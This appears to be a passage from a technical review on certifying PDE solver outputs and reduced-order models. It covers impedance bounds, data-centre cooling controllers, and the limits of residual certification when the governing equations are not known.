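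*Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) describes a check that does not depend on how the solver works. The test problem is finding the electrical impedance between an electrode in heart tissue and a grounded boundary. The solver must supply the voltage everywhere, with the right values at the boundaries, and a current that conserves charge exactly. Any such voltage gives a lower bound on the true impedance, and any such current gives an upper bound.

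Two 1-ohm resistors in series with 1 volt across them illustrate the principle. The true voltage at the midpoint is 0.5 volts, and the true resistance is 2 ohms. If someone guesses 0.6 volts, the power in the resistors is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 watts, which gives a lower bound on the resistance of 1/0.52 ≈ 1.92 ohms. Conservation of charge requires the same current through both resistors, so the current gives an upper bound of exactly 2 ohms. Computing these bounds doesn't require knowing the true resistance.

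Dovelos put five bugs into a correct solver. All five versions passed the usual test, in which engineers refine the grid and see whether the answer converges, because a solver for the wrong equations can converge as smoothly as a correct one. The separate check caught all five bugs, including one that changed the impedance by only 0.2%. It also certified a solver written by Claude Opus 5.5 to within 0.1%, and showed that a program written by a smaller language model never solved the equation.

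When neural networks predicted the weights of a reduced basis, the certified intervals were at most 0.0021% wide for inputs within the range of the training data. Outside that range, the intervals widened to between 0.3% and 25% but still contained the true value in all 14 tests. Conformal intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% contained it in none of the 14.

For neural operators that predicted every grid value separately, the intervals were valid but more than a thousand times wider than the impedance itself. In one test, the operators' typical voltage error was only 0.36 millivolts on a scale of 1 volt. But some grid cells near the electrode's edges are about a nanometre thick, and an error of 0.1 millivolts in the voltage difference across one of them creates a false field of 100,000 volts per metre. The impedance calculated from the predicted voltages was 98–99% too low, so the wide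 intervals correctly indicated that the predictions were poor.

The reduced-basis prediction takes about a millisecond, but certifying it takes about a second, so certification limits how fast a controller could act. A second is fine for cooling a building but far too long for a car that brakes in steps of a tenth of a second. Dovelos tested only one steady, linear problem.

### Were reduced models the first verifiable world models?

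In July 2026 Ghosh, an independent researcher, argued that reduced models were verifiable world models long before the term became popular. Reduced models compress observations into a few numbers, predict how those numbers respond to actions, and turn the predictions back into a full description. Unlike most learned world models, they come with error estimates. An early face recognition system, *eigenfaces* (1991), used a simple form of this error check. It represented pictures as weighted sums of standard face patterns and classified any picture it couldn't reconstruct well as not a face.

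Ghosh's main example is a model for cooling a data centre. It reduced the readings of about 100 temperature sensors to ten or fewer numbers and predicted how the air would respond to new cooling settings. Within the range of its data, the estimated uncertainty was a few percent. Outside that range it was about 10%, and the model set a limit of tens of seconds on how far ahead a controller could rely on its predictions. In tests at a research facility, the controller used tens of percent less cooling energy than the usual cautious settings.

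The similarity in structure is convincing, but the data centre is weak evidence for certification. The model comes from Ghosh's own earlier work, *Transient reduced-order convective heat transfer modeling for a data center* (2013), which built it from temperature measurements, so there was no trusted equation from which to compute a residual. Ghosh calls the error estimate an analytical bound, but acknowledges that some local errors outside the data exceeded 10% and that the model's constants came from experiments at that one facility. A safety proof would need a limit on those local errors, since one overheated rack is enough to cause damage.

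Ghosh also writes that no accepted method calculates a certificate in advance for each prediction by a neural model of a system's dynamics. Haasdonk and colleagues had come close four years earlier. Their bound is calculated after the prediction, but a controller can still wait for it before acting.

The most useful part of the paper is its proposal to have a powerful learned model propose actions and to check each one with a certified reduced model before accepting it. Suppose the air entering the servers must stay below 27 °C, and the learned model proposes a warmer setting to save energy. The reduced model predicts a maximum of 26.1 °C. With the total allowance of 0.8 °C from the earlier example, the air can reach at most 26.9 °C, so the system accepts the setting. With an allowance of 1.2 °C, the air could reach 27.3 °C, so the system would have to reject the setting.

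This design divides the work in the same way as the black-box simplex architecture, with a specific candidate for the checking model. Ghosh presents it as a research direction and has not built it. It would suit slow processes with well-understood physics, such as heating and some chemical production. The reduced model would have trouble with moving fronts, and it could not detect dangers outside its equations, such as staff propping open a fire door because of a plan's cooling setting.

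### Without trusted equations

The residual can't be computed without knowing the equations, but knowing their general form can be enough for a weaker guarantee. In *Probabilistic error estimation for non-intrusive reduced models learned from data*, Uy and Peherstorfer assume that a system follows a linear equation of the kind that describes heat conduction, with coefficients the modeller doesn't know. They show how to recover what the residual bound needs from recorded data. Their guarantee is probabilistic and depends on the system having that form.

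Residual certification doesn't extend to learned weather models. Hsiang and colleagues exclude them because no complete, known equation covers everything the network predicts. Pedestrian behavior and the effects of new drugs are even further from having such an equation. For these, engineers have to measure errors and rely on the statistical bounds described earlier.

A measured average error is a poor substitute for an error bound, because local errors can be much larger than the average. *Applications of POD-based reduced order model to the rapid prediction* describes a data-centre model that has an average error of about 0.5 °C and takes a thousandth of the full simulation's computing time. *Reduced order thermal modeling of data centers via distributed sensor data*, by Samadiani, Joshi and colleagues, reports a similar average of 0.68 °C for another model, but a largest local error of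 about 8 °C. With a limit of 27 °C, a controller that allowed for such an error everywhere would have to keep the predicted temperature below 19 °C, and would lose much of the energy saving the model was meant to provide.
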